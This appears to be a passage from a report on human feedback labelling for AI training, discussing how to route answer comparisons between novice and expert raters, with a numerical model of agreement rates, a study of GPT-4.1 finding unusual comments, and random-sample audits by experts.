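A developer could also use novices for most comparisons and experts for the rest, but it is hard to know which comparisons to send to the experts. Choosing the ones on which novices disagree can fail to pick out the conflict cases, where experts are most needed. In the numerical model, the novices' votes split about four to one whether or not the better-looking answer is correct, so the developer can't use the split to identify those cases.

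Agreement depends heavily on which comparisons go to experts. In the model, a very large crowd is wrong only on the 15 conflict cases in every 100 comparisons. If experts take over 20 of the 100 at random, they will correct about three errors, raising agreement from 85% to 88%. If the 20 include 12 of the conflict cases, agreement rises to 97%.

The facts that experts name in workshops could guide which cases go to experts. For example, a developer might send every privacy question involving children to a lawyer. AI could also help to find unusual answers. In a study by Nam and colleagues, GPT-4.1 found 87% of the comments that teachers most often picked as the odd one out for maths, and 62% for essays. Guessing would find about 25%. But a comment can be unusual because it is better than the others, and a common mistake won't look unusual.

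Whatever the selection method, experts should also rate a random sample of comparisons, including some on which the crowd was unanimous. If they disagree with the crowd on 30 comparisons in a sample of 200, the overall rate of disagreement is probably between 10% and 20%. The experts can then sort those 30 into groups. If most belong together, for instance because the wrong answer overlooks where someone lives, the developer can send that type of question to experts from then on.
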